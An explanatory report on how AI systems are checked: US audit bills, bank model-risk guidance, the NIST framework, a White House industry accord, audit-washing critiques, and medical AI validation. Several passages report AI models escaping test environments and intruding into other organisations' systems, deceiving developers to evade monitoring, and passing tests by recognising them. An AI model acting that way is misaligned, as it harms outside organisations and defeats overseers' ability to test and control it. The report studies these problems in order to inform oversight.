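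Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard would give an assessor much less guidance than a fixed limit. Two competent firms could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a small chance of a disaster.

The draft would not let CAISI veto a release. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that attorneys general could ask a court to block a release. Fathom, which helped develop the idea of these organisations and campaigns for it, contrasts the draft with proposals from two developers. Anthropic's would let the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role.

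The draft would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the proposed system weak and objected that it would often stop states from protecting their residents. For these critics, a federal audit requirement could leave people with less protection than they would otherwise have.

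On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its first cosponsors. It would set duties by developer size and keep the independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also changes which events count as critical safety incidents. The June draft included any failure of a model's safeguards. The July bill replaces this with actual harm from a catastrophic risk, but adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises such a risk.

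None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Delay, cost and rules that age

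Opponents of compulsory approval argue that delay is harmful, especially when foreign rivals do not have to wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions of June 2026 could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. Supporters usually reply that a short review with a fixed deadline does little harm compared with a serious accident. OpenAI waited 12 days between the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the reported permission for a broad launch. But a short review is also less thorough, and the Congressional Research Service cautioned that the order might not allow enough time to identify the risks.

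Some of the delay comes from poor preparation. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Europe postponed its rules because standards and authorities were not ready. Both cases suggest a legislature should pay for the staff and finish the standards before the duty begins, although waiting for them leaves people unprotected.

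Cost is a greater problem for small firms, which have fewer sales to cover the price of an assessment. The American proposals exempt them from most duties, while the European Union keeps the duties and simplifies the paperwork. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, use a short form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. The European approach suits ordinary systems better, since recruitment software from a firm of ten people can reject as many applicants as software from a large one. The American exemption makes more sense for frontier models, because few small firms can afford to train them. But under the June draft, a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as a frontier developer, however capable its model.

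Rules written for today's systems can also become obsolete. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may soon cover ordinary models, or miss dangerous ones that need less computing power. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF (2026), called the basic design of the June draft "a step in the right direction" but asked for a threshold that could change over time. The FDA can partly address the same problem by authorising a plan for future changes along with the device, so that a developer can retrain the software within agreed limits without a new application.

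Flexible rules give officials more discretion. The June order lets the NSA move its threshold as models improve, but the tests behind it are classified. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. Supporters of a statute would let officials update the technical details but require them to publish the criteria and defend their decisions in court.

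Requiring a test by law does not make it a good test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes effective assessment as an unsolved technical and policy problem, because it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend and to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Compulsory checks would still give assessors access to firms that now refuse it, and give authorities grounds to act on the findings. But if the tests are poor, an unsafe system could pass them and gain official approval.

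## The case for companies checking their own systems

The engineers who build an AI system usually know the most about how it could fail. They chose its training data, saw earlier versions fail and can read its logs at any time. An outside assessor must learn this from scratch, often in a few weeks and from documents the developer chose. Supporters of internal control want a company's own staff to do most of the checking, with outsiders mainly confirming that they do it properly.

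### What insiders can do

A company's staff can test a system throughout its development, whereas a government review just before release comes too late to prevent failures during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. The people running the tests were best placed to notice and intervene, although the incidents also show that the companies' own controls had failed.

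Insiders can also act at once. An engineer who finds a fault can halt a training run or tighten a filter the same day, without an access agreement or a court order. Managers can cancel a launch, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when a new model fell short in the company's own safety tests, according to Reuters.

Internal checks also keep secrets inside the company. A thorough outside audit of a frontier model may require access to its weights or to details of its safeguards, and everyone who receives that information could leak it or have it stolen.

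Outside checks depend on a company's internal work. Auditors at the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose mostly accept the company's statements, and an assessor with three weeks cannot redo all of a developer's tests if they were careless. Under the AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems in Europe will assess themselves. Even people who distrust developers therefore have reason to want good internal control.

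The main weakness of internal control is that the people who find a fault work for the people who may not want to hear about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff knew about the danger but lacked the authority to make the company act. Banks have faced a similar problem for longer, and banking supervisors have set out what internal critics need to be effective.

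### How US banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate future losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The guidance applied to all banking organisations under the Federal Reserve's supervision, with allowance for their size and complexity, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

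The basic method remains in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text in April 2026. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. It would go through these steps:

1. The bank adds the model to an inventory of all the models it is developing or using. Managers can then see which models matter most and which rely on the same data or assumptions, so that one error could affect several at once.
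2. The developers write down the model's purpose and test it on data they did not use to build it, including data from a different period.
3. Other staff validate the model, usually before its first use. They question its assumptions, for instance that future borrowers will resemble past ones, and compare its predictions with actual defaults.
4. Staff continue to monitor the model as customers and markets change. If its predictions become less accurate, they adjust or rebuild it.
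5. Internal auditors check whether this process is rigorous and whether staff follow it. They generally do not repeat the validation.

The 2011 guidance also called for managers to report regularly to the board of directors on significant model risks. Osterrieder's course slides on the framework put board oversight at the top, together with a model risk committee and "three lines of defense". In banking, the three lines are usually the staff who build and use the models, an independent risk team, and internal audit.

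The guiding principle in 2011 was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises with each approval, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore their objections. By this standard, the reported events at OpenAI were a failure of influence.

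Effective challenge does not remove all risk. The OCC (2011) advised banks to limit a model's use, monitor its performance and supplement its results with other information. Osterrieder's slides cite the "London Whale" affair, in which traders altered a model to lower its risk estimates. The affair led to heavy losses at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, a year after the guidance came out.

### What changed in 2026

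The agencies relaxed their approach in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

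The new text keeps effective challenge, including the call for experts with enough independence and standing to bring about changes. But it does not mention the board of directors, and it makes rigour the standard for validation rather than the validators' place in the organisation. The 2011 guidance generally called for validators who were not responsible for developing or using the model. A bank can still separate validators from the model's developers and users, and the agencies warn about conflicts of interest between the two groups.

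The agencies also left out generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that discusses loans with customers. Banks have to work out suitable controls for the chatbot themselves. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) noted in July that the agencies planned to ask for information on both kinds of AI.

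Banks also have stronger reasons than many AI developers to check their models honestly. A bank that misjudges borrowers loses its own money, and government examiners inspect large banks regularly. The developer of recruitment software may lose nothing when the software wrongly rejects an applicant. AI developers could copy a bank's inventory and validation team, but they would still lack its outside supervision and its exposure to losses from its own mistakes. Even in banking, the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so the method is not mainly designed to protect people whom a model treats unfairly.

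### The NIST framework

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a more general method, the *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is for organisations of any size that build or use AI, and it divides their work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The developer of the recruitment software could use it as follows.

Govern applies to the whole company. Senior managers accept responsibility for decisions about risk, assign and train people for each task, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan how to retire them safely. The developer would decide at this stage who can stop a release.

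To Map the risks, staff write down the software's purpose, setting and likely users, and the people its mistakes could harm, including applicants who may never know that software ranked them. They also record what it cannot do reliably and any risks from other firms' components. The company should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

Under Measure, staff choose tests for the risks they have found and run them in conditions similar to actual use. They might compare how often the software rejects men and women with similar qualifications. NIST wants independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, to take part regularly. The company should record the risks it cannot measure, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a good one.

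Manage means acting on the results. The company ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each one. It may conclude that it should not release the software. If it goes ahead, it needs a plan for monitoring, incidents, and appeals from users and others affected, as well as a way to switch the software off.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same software. NIST does not certify companies that use the framework, whereas an outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001.

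Developers of frontier models have also written rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as protocols for keeping the risks of advanced models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that new laws increasingly treat the policies as a means of external accountability and base reporting requirements on them. But each company writes its own policy and can revise it, so the company decides how demanding the policy is.

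### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The company leaders who signed were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

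The text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is short. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
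2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of checkers. It also has to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

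This closely resembles the traditional arrangement in banks, with an outside assessor added. The signatories therefore accepted that self-checking alone is not enough. However, the assessor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. A company could set a lax limit on its models' hacking abilities, enforce that limit perfectly and receive a favourable report. The assessor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing the findings or giving the assessor a veto over a release.

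The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had criticised the discretion that the June order gave officials, but in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) he called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. He thought that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

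### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. Officials and company representatives agreed on the first dates on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, appears in place of xAI.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
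|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

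None of these dates had arrived when Stan's article appeared on 6 December, so no company could yet have missed one. The commitments are also loose. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and hold its board meeting a month later, before the auditor had found anything to report.

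### Who counts as an independent assessor

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, welcomed the accord but objected that it leaves the third layer undefined. The accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warned that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Another might agree a scope so narrow that it left out major risks, so that customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

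Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, transparent methods and independent review of their work. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, as she discloses in her article, and strict entry requirements could keep out competitors, so it has a financial interest in these proposals. But anyone can check her main point against the accord, which calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without defining independence.

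The signatories' best answer to her objection is that the accord is a first step. On the day of the signing, before she objected, Zuckerberg said that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it a start. The companies could use their regular meetings to agree on assessors' qualifications and rules about conflicts of interest. But the minimum standards they have promised for January cover their own controls, not the assessors. Unless they settle the matter before 31 December, each company will decide for itself which assessors are independent enough to hire.

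## The case against relying on assurance

A developer can hire a lenient assessor and show its customers a favourable report. Some sceptics fear that such reports make bad systems look acceptable. Others doubt that even an honest, capable assessor could establish whether the most advanced models are safe. People who want faster adoption object that checks cost too much and keep useful systems from those who need them. Critics who distrust lenient reports mostly want stronger consequences for companies, while those who object to delay want fewer checks.

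### Audit-washing

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, beginning in the early 1980s. Power calls the results "rituals of verification". Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they check its records and internal controls, and its staff learn to work in ways that are easy to record. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) describes the audit trail itself as a "formative process", which helps to explain why these effects persist.

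The recruitment software from earlier sections shows how this could happen with AI. An assessor can confirm in a day that the developer has a fairness policy, a risk register and minutes of the relevant meetings. Finding out whether the software rejects good applicants is much harder, because nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done in the job. An assessor on a fixed fee will tend to check the documents. Customers may then mistake a report on those documents for an assessment of the software.

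Goodman and Tréhu (2022), in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, use "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance of compliance with laws or norms. They give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements, which often require a company to obtain an outside assessment that measures it against its own goals. One such assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Goodman and Tréhu see a similar weakness in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Auditors under the Act verify that a very large platform has assessed its risks and that its precautions match its own findings, but they do not have to assess the risks themselves.

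A demanding audit may also change little. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors' final report in July 2020 was severe, calling some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook had not committed to adopting their recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the audit "a road map without a vehicle". The case shows that candid auditors are not enough if the company can ignore them, although this was not specifically an audit of algorithms.

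In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for such consequences across the field. They collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. Only some audits led to changes or penalties. Among academic studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability.

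Journalists' investigations had the most impact. They helped bring about a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing adverts. Campaigners won court cases, and Britain's Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

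These results do not prove that paid audits achieve less. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations in each field, and a journalist publishes successes that a consultant may have to keep confidential. A company might fix a fault that its auditor found without telling the public. But this secrecy is itself an objection to private audits, because outsiders cannot tell a useful one from a worthless one. HireVue let people read its audit only after they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, warns that claims to have passed an audit are difficult to verify and could make harm worse.

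Even after the first wave of AI audits, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats the warning that powerful interests can use audits to create an impression of accountability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. As an example, it cites New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which it says appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

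Some of the critics have also proposed reforms. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who worked on Birhane and colleagues' study, also co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, which draws on other industries to design a better system of third-party audits. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, Raji recommends a national system for reporting incidents, which would show auditors where to look first. An independent board would certify auditors and set standards, and regulators would require companies to give certified auditors the data they need. These measures would make it harder for a company to limit an audit to its paperwork.

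Supporters can also argue that AI auditors may simply be at an earlier stage than financial auditors. Goodman and Tréhu note that when company audits first became compulsory in England in the mid-19th century, auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or set qualifications. The United States required audited accounts from public companies only after the stock market crash of 1929. However, Power was describing countries that already had a mature accounting profession, so standards and qualifications may not be enough to stop auditors from concentrating on paperwork. Audit-washing is a problem of design if assessors chosen and paid by someone other than the company find more faults and companies have to act on them, but the sceptics are right to distrust the whole method if those assessors produce equally favourable reports.

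### An immature science

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it is unable to. A model that passes might still behave dangerously with a tool or a request that nobody tried, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the test. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in use. If such a model would pass the tests half the time and a safe one would always pass, a pass lowers the chance of misbehaviour only to about 11%.

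Researchers also lack agreed measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on how to measure models' capabilities and real-world effects as still "immature and fragmented". It identifies an "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and performance afterwards, and adds that nobody can design tests for every failure when a model has so many possible uses.

Testing a model's alignment is especially difficult. An assessor can test a capability by asking a model to break into a practice computer system and seeing whether it succeeds. To test alignment, the assessor has to establish whether the model would do this without being told to if it had the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a "significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment*, and describes such evaluations as "still nascent".

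Anthropic has run into these limits with its own safety policy. The first version, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Keeping that commitment depended on being able to tell when a model had reached a level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but that it could not be sure whether they had passed it. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers".

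Anthropic's models, for example, had passed most of the tests of biological weapons capability that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

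The new policy separates the protections Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces public safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's admission is credible because it weakens the company's own claims about safety. But it also helps to justify looser promises, and it confirms the sceptics' fear that a company may change the rule when test results are inconclusive.

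In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its training, monitoring and evaluation showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Part of its case for the model was that earlier models had been in use for some time without consistently defying instructions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic admitted this. An older model's good behaviour is poor evidence about a newer one if the concern comes from the difference in their abilities.

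Many developers and researchers hope to combine such evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that frontier safety cases often treat a model as safe because its developer could not find a problem at the point of release. To certify an aircraft engine, engineers explain how their design decisions reduced the chance of an accident, as well as showing that test flights did not crash. Without such an explanation, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. The paper also discusses the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases can distort researchers' judgement and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence.

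Developers may not yet be able to make a sound argument that the most capable models are safe. They would have to show that a model is not concealing its aims and that nobody could steal its weights. Meeting the strictest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report cited by Anthropic. A company that waited until it could make the full argument might lose its position to less careful rivals, so it has a strong motive to accept a weaker argument.

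The case against relying on assurance is weaker for simpler systems. According to *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, some assurance methods already work for narrow applications, but those for large language models are "in their infancy". A hospital can test the pneumonia tool because it knows what the tool is for and what counts as a mistake. Sceptics who generalise from frontier models to all AI overlook this difference.

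Feakins and colleagues want developers of frontier models to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the system. A developer worried about biological weapons could change the training data or method to limit what the model learns, and record why it expected the change to work. Managers could consider the dangers of a new design before anyone built it. Assessors would then have more to examine than final tests. But AI developers understand how training produces behaviour much less well than aircraft engineers understand why engines fail, so a record of careful decisions would still leave serious doubt.

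Supporters can also reply that an inconclusive test is useful if a company has decided in advance how to respond to doubt. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards when it could not rule out the danger, and says its policy led it to build better filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons. These results justify testing, but not the claim that a model is safe because it passed. A pass deserves more confidence than the sceptics give it only if testing before deployment predicts performance in use.

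### Cost and delay

People who want faster adoption argue that waiting does harm. If the pneumonia tool would help doctors at one hospital treat two more patients a month in time, six months of validation would deny that benefit to 12 people. Nobody would know who they were, whereas a patient harmed by an approved tool could blame the officials who approved it. Officials and assessors therefore have reason to be too cautious. Even Goodman and Tréhu, who favour audits, accept that fear of liability may lead to "excessive caution". Critics of delay also want the tool compared with current practice, in which tired radiologists miss cases, rather than with perfection.

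The fixed costs of assurance favour large firms. Brundage and colleagues put the cheapest kind of frontier audit at about $300,000. That would be 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 10% for one with sales of $3 million. A large company may already employ compliance staff, and may welcome a requirement that keeps out competitors. A shortage of assessors would raise prices and lengthen waits. Goodman and Tréhu report that in 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that only 10 to 20 firms were reputable auditors of algorithms. Many more firms now sell AI assurance.

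AI also changes so quickly that a slow check can delay a product and still describe an old version, as Anthropic found with its laboratory studies. The worry about foreign competition has influenced policy. Anthropic, which wants more government action on safety, observed in February 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Supporters reply that waiting harms patients only if the tool works. In the earlier example, the pneumonia tool did worse at the hospital than in its developer's trial, and the hospital could not have known this without checking. The hospital can shorten the wait by running the tool on live films in shadow mode and then introducing it gradually. Good evidence can also speed up adoption, because a cautious buyer may refuse a product it cannot judge. This could help a small, unknown developer more than a famous one that customers already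 trust.

Some evidence suggests that large developers can bear the cost. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 "at reasonable costs" to its operations, although it warned that this might not hold for more capable models. This does not show that a firm with ten employees could bear the cost. Supporters of assurance need to show that simpler paperwork and shared reports lower the cost for such firms without making the check worthless.

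The amount of checking needed before release depends largely on whether monitoring can find failures in time to act. If a hospital can notice within days that an AI tool is missing cases and switch it off, a shorter trial may be a reasonable risk. A long trial is easier to justify when failures take months to appear or nobody can reverse the harm, as when software rejects a job applicant who never learns the reason.

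## Does testing before deployment predict performance in use?

A test predicts performance in use only as far as its conditions match those of use. In medicine, the patients, the equipment and the people who act on the results can all differ. Developers and hospitals therefore test medical AI in stages that get closer to real use. They start with data held back from training, move to data from another site, run the tool alongside current practice without acting on its results, and sometimes finish with a randomised trial. The evidence on how well the early stages predict the later ones is unusually good in medicine, because hospitals usually find out which patients were ill.

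### Held-out data and other sites

Before training a model, developers usually set aside some of their data and test the finished model on it. A good result on this held-out data shows that the model has learned patterns that carry over to new cases, rather than just memorising old ones. If the data came from one hospital, the result is weak evidence of how the model will perform at others, because the held-out cases come from the same scanners, staff and years as the training data. The result will also overstate the model's performance if the developer tries many versions on the same held-out data and keeps the best.

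Testing at another site removes some of these problems. A hospital that had no part in the training runs the model on its own records and compares the predictions with what happened. This can expose a model that depends on one hospital's habits, such as which patients its doctors choose to scan. But the records are usually old, and a good result at one new hospital does not guarantee a good result at another. Neither kind of test shows whether the model will work with live data, or what staff will do with its output.

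### Silent running

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe how a silent trial, another name for shadow mode, exposed a serious fault in a model their Toronto team had built. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-out data it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen infant who needs surgery a higher score than a randomly chosen infant who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

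The team then ran the model silently from August to December 2020. On 523 new kidney scans its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it marked every kidney as needing surgery. The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blockage on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which gave the model slightly different input even after the usual processing. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of scans, and its AUROC in a second silent trial was 0.91.

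Testing on held-out data could not have exposed this fault, because the held-out files had the same format as the training files. The silent trial exposed it before any doctor relied on the model. The trial could not show whether the model would help doctors make better decisions, because they never saw its predictions.

Hospitals also run silent trials in very different ways. A review led by Adelaide researchers found no clear guidelines for these trials and wide variation in how teams measured success, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A buyer told that a tool passed a silent trial should ask how long it ran, on which patients, and what result would have counted as a failure.

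### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a tool that is equally accurate in testing and in use can give many more false alarms in use. Two figures usually describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity, the share of well patients it does not flag. How often an alert is right also depends on how many patients are ill.

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The developer tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom 20% are ill, and a hospital then uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 2% are ill.

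| | Developer's test (20% ill) | Hospital (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Well patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total alerts | 260 | 116 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 16% |

The general formula for the share of alerts that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is:

(sensitivity × share ill) ÷ [(sensitivity × share ill) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share ill)]

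For the hospital, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. This is lower than in the test because well patients make up far more of the hospital's patients, and the tool wrongly flags a tenth of them. Its ability to tell ill patients from well ones has not changed. Developers often include many ill patients in a test because they need enough cases to measure sensitivity, so the share of correct alerts can be much higher in the test than in use. A hospital can make its own estimate if it knows how common the illness is among its patients. That estimate will be wrong if sensitivity or specificity changes, for instance because the hospital's well patients have other diseases that look similar on a scan.

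### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

In a study published in 2021, researchers tested the model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At their alert threshold, the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct (as reported in Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

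One likely reason is that Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well in a test by reflecting that suspicion. Epic had also judged the model against a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria.

Later studies found that performance varied greatly between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues combined three studies, including the one from Michigan, and got an average AUROC of 0.65. They did the same for other Epic tools, using 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients in total.

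| What the Epic tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's condition getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

The outside result was lower for all six tools. The gap was tiny for two of them and large for three, and a hospital could not have told from Epic's own figures which tools to distrust. Some of the gap arose because researchers tested the tools on unusual groups. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, while the third covered a broader group of older adults and found an AUROC of 0.82. But hospitals also use tools on unusual groups, so the gap still matters.

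Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they predicted performance in use fairly well.

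Most alerts were still wrong. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUROC of 0.92, but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was 0.85 and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The Oregon percentage was higher because sepsis was more than three times as common among patients there.

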